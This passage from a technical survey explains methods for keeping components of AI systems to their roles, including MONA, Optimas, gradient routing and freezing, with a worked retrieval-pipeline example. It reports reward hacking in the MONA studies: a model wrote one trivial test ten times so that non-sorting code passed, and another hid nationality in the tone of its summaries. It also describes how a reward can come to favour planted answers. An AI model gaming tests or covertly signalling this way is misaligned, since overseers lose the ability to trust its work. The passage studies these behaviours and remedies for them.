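Scoring each step separately doesn't keep the steps to their named roles if training also rewards an early step for later success. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a language model that first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of the tests it passes, minus a penalty for length. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code.

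Suppose the model can either write ten varied tests and pass seven, or write one easy test ten times and pass every copy. All the tests are correct. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards are:

| | Varied tests | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the code | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for test writing, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit for test writing, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

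Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with later reward, so it favours easy tests. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on that step's own reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happened later.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, on 649 problems. The models given ordinary training earned more reward, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. On a list-sorting problem, the model with ordinary training wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list, although the eight extra characters added a length penalty of 0.016.

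The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

The last row of the table also shows a limit of MONA, which removes the pressure towards easy tests but doesn't reward variety. The model presumably keeps much of the variety it began with, and if easy tests were more often correct, MONA would slightly favour them too. A designer who wants tests to cover the whole problem has to include coverage in the overseer's judgement.

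The source of that judgement also matters. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when a monitor judged the summaries, but not when the researchers scored each summary by the decision a frozen model made from it.

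By the same logic, freezing Cao and colleagues' solver and rewarding the decomposer whenever the solver succeeds would still encourage the decomposer to plant answers in its questions. A designer could instead use MONA to train the decomposer only on a judgement of its questions. The solver's success would then not affect the decomposer's reward, but the decomposer could still be rewarded for planting an answer if the judge mistook it for a helpful detail.

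MONA also prevents a system from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step either, such as code that simply lists the expected test answers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of then-current systems to try better monitoring first.

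### Optimas: a local reward for the final score

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, also give each part its own reward, but they learn that reward from the system's final score. They run the system up to one part, sample two possible outputs, and run the remaining parts several times from each. The output with the higher average final score becomes the preferred one. A reward model then learns to rank such pairs by minimising

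−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Here *r*⁺ is the local reward for the preferred output and *r*⁻ is the local reward for the other. The method then improves one part at a time and keeps a change only if it also raises the final score on a small validation set. It can adjust a part's prompt, settings, choice of model or weights, so it also works with models that a designer can access only through an interface.

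Across five systems, the final score rose by an average of 11.92% over what Wu and colleagues call the best baseline. But on two of the five, another method or the original system did better than that baseline. Measured against the best alternative for each system, the average gain is 10.6%. The local rewards ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time, while a general language model acting as judge did no better than chance.

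A reward of this kind doesn't keep a component to its role. Suppose a decomposer's question with "#1" leads to the right answer in two of five runs, and the version with "Nepal" does so in four of five. Optimas labels "Nepal" as the better output. The reward model's loss is about 2.13 if it scores "#1" 2 points higher, but only 0.13 if it scores "Nepal" 2 points higher, so the local reward learns to favour the planted answer.

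In one of Wu and colleagues' systems, the local reward for the module that writes the answer came to score short answers higher, because the final measure penalises extra words. That was harmless, but it shows that the local reward follows the final measure and not the module's stated role. A designer can change the measure to deduct 0.5 for each planted answer. "Nepal" then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, less than the 0.4 for "#1", and the local reward should learn to score the intended question higher. The designer would need a test that detects planted answers.

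### Choosing where learning happens

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which examples, without changing the reward. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a small grid with two kinds of goal, diamonds and ghosts. Its network had an expert for each goal and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the trainer could see which goal the agent had reached, only the expert for that goal learned from the episode, not the other expert, and the gate learned to choose it. When the trainer couldn't see the goal, the whole network learned as usual.

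Afterwards, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5% of the goals visible to the trainer, this agent did about as well as the alternatives with 30%. An agent trained the ordinary way, with a penalty for visible ghosts, learned to avoid those ghosts but still went to hidden ones.

Cloud and colleagues directed a 700-million-parameter language model's learning about 20 virology terms to a chosen group of neurons. After they removed those neurons and briefly retrained the model, its prediction loss was 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. They warn that the results depend heavily on which examples and neurons the designer chooses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) block updates to the weights directly. They consider the earlier method more disruptive because it also changes what the rest of the network learns.

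More recent work with larger models has found similar trade-offs. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gradient routing often led to lower performance on the intended task than a simple penalty did. Useful skills can form in the part the designer plans to remove, and unwanted behaviour can remain in the part that is kept.

A simpler method is to freeze one part while another learns. Suppose an engineer trains a robot's vision module on true positions, freezes it, and then trains the controller. The vision module can't then learn to output false positions that help the controller. But freezing also preserves any existing fault, and the loan experiment shows that a part can learn to exploit a frozen one. Ward and colleagues trained one set of added weights on examples of unwanted behaviour, froze it, and then trained another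 set on the remaining data. Gradient routing, which trained both sets together, worked better, though the researchers ran each method only once.

### The remedies compared

The figures below come from different tasks and measures, so they can't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Cause it removes | Measured cost or effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tasks | Labels for a task that uses the same concepts | Several meanings fit the labels | Wrong maps for the car fell from 26 to 3 | Some concepts may stay confused |
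| Concept or module labels | Labelled outputs for the part | The part never learned its role | Concept score rose from 4% to 96% with one label per concept | Unlabelled cases can stay wrong |
| Less capacity or narrower input | Freedom to redesign the part | One part can do another's work | 2.5 points of accuracy in an image network, with pretraining | The part may lack information it needs |
| Separate rewards | A reward for each role | Only the total reward matters | Higher scores on the fruit task and in NetHack | Forecasts may ignore other parts' choices |
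| End conditions and pseudo-rewards | A value for each possible ending | The subtask can end in the wrong place | Four extra steps in the two-door example | A bad end condition can cause a loop |
| Switching cost | A cost suited to the task | Options shrink to single steps | Scores rose in four games, then fell when the cost was too high | One option may take over |
| Influence bonus | Weights and word probabilities | A teammate does all the work | Average score rose from 52.0 to 58.4, with two other changes | Rewards bad influence too |
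| Role Anchor | Weights, word probabilities and an effective role prompt | Training erodes the prompt's effect | 6.7 and 25.3 points of accuracy | Preserves the faults of a weak prompt |
| Reward or penalty from a judge | Weights and a judging model | The final reward ignores overstepping | 5.3 points of student success for the tutor; no loss in medical search | Training can exploit the judge |
| Role statement in every message | Access to prompts | The role prompt loses influence | Echoing rate of 9% in the models tested | Occasional reminders did not work |
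| Message correction | Text and role contracts | Agents take over teammates' jobs | 2.8 more model calls per task | Can delete useful ideas |
| MONA | Weights and a judgement of each step | Early steps get credit for later success | Lower training reward, better code on separate tests | Cheating within one step |
| Optimas | Repeated runs with a final score | It is unclear which part helped | 10.6% average gain in score | Rewards planted answers |
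| Gradient routing | Weights and labels for some examples | Different functions mix in one part | Loss rose by 0.032 on ordinary text | Skills can form in the wrong part |
| Freezing | Control over training, and a part that already works | Parts adapt to each other's errors | Effect on roles not measured | Other parts can exploit the frozen one |

### A retrieval pipeline behind an interface

Suppose a company uses two language models to answer employees' questions about its travel rules. The first model writes a search query, a search program finds passages in the current rules, and the second model, the reader, answers from those passages. The company reaches both models through an interface that lets it change the prompts and read the text, but not change the weights or see word probabilities.

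The reader's role matters because the rules change several times a year and auditors compare the answers with the passages. Without access to the weights, the company can't use Role Anchor, MONA or gradient routing. It can still change the prompts, limit what each model receives, check messages and use Optimas to choose among prompts.

The company first needs to know whether the reader follows the passages. It can test this with a passage swap, using questions whose answers changed between last year's rules and this year's. It can then check that the reader declines to answer when given unrelated passages.

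Suppose the current prompt gets 90% of ordinary questions right but only 60% of those about changed rules. With a stricter prompt, the reader must copy the sentence that supports its answer, and a short program checks that the sentence is in the passage. This version gets 86% of ordinary questions right and 90% of those about changed rules. It loses 4 points on ordinary questions and gains 30 on changed rules, so it is more accurate overall if more than about 12% of questions concern changed rules. If 20% do, it is 86.8% accurate, compared with 84.0% for the current prompt. The company may prefer it even below 12% if an outdated answer does more harm than a declined one.

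The program can't check whether the copied sentence supports the answer. The reader could answer from memory and copy any sentence from the passage. The company can give another model only the question, the answer and the sentence, and ask whether the sentence is enough to justify the answer. This adds one call per question.

If the company uses Optimas to improve the prompts further, it has to include questions about changed rules in the score. With ordinary questions alone, Optimas would select the original prompt because it scores higher, 90% to 86%. With the realistic mix, the reader has to follow the passages to get the best score. The company should keep the test with unrelated passages out of this process, and repeat both tests whenever the provider updates a model, because the update may change a prompt's effect.
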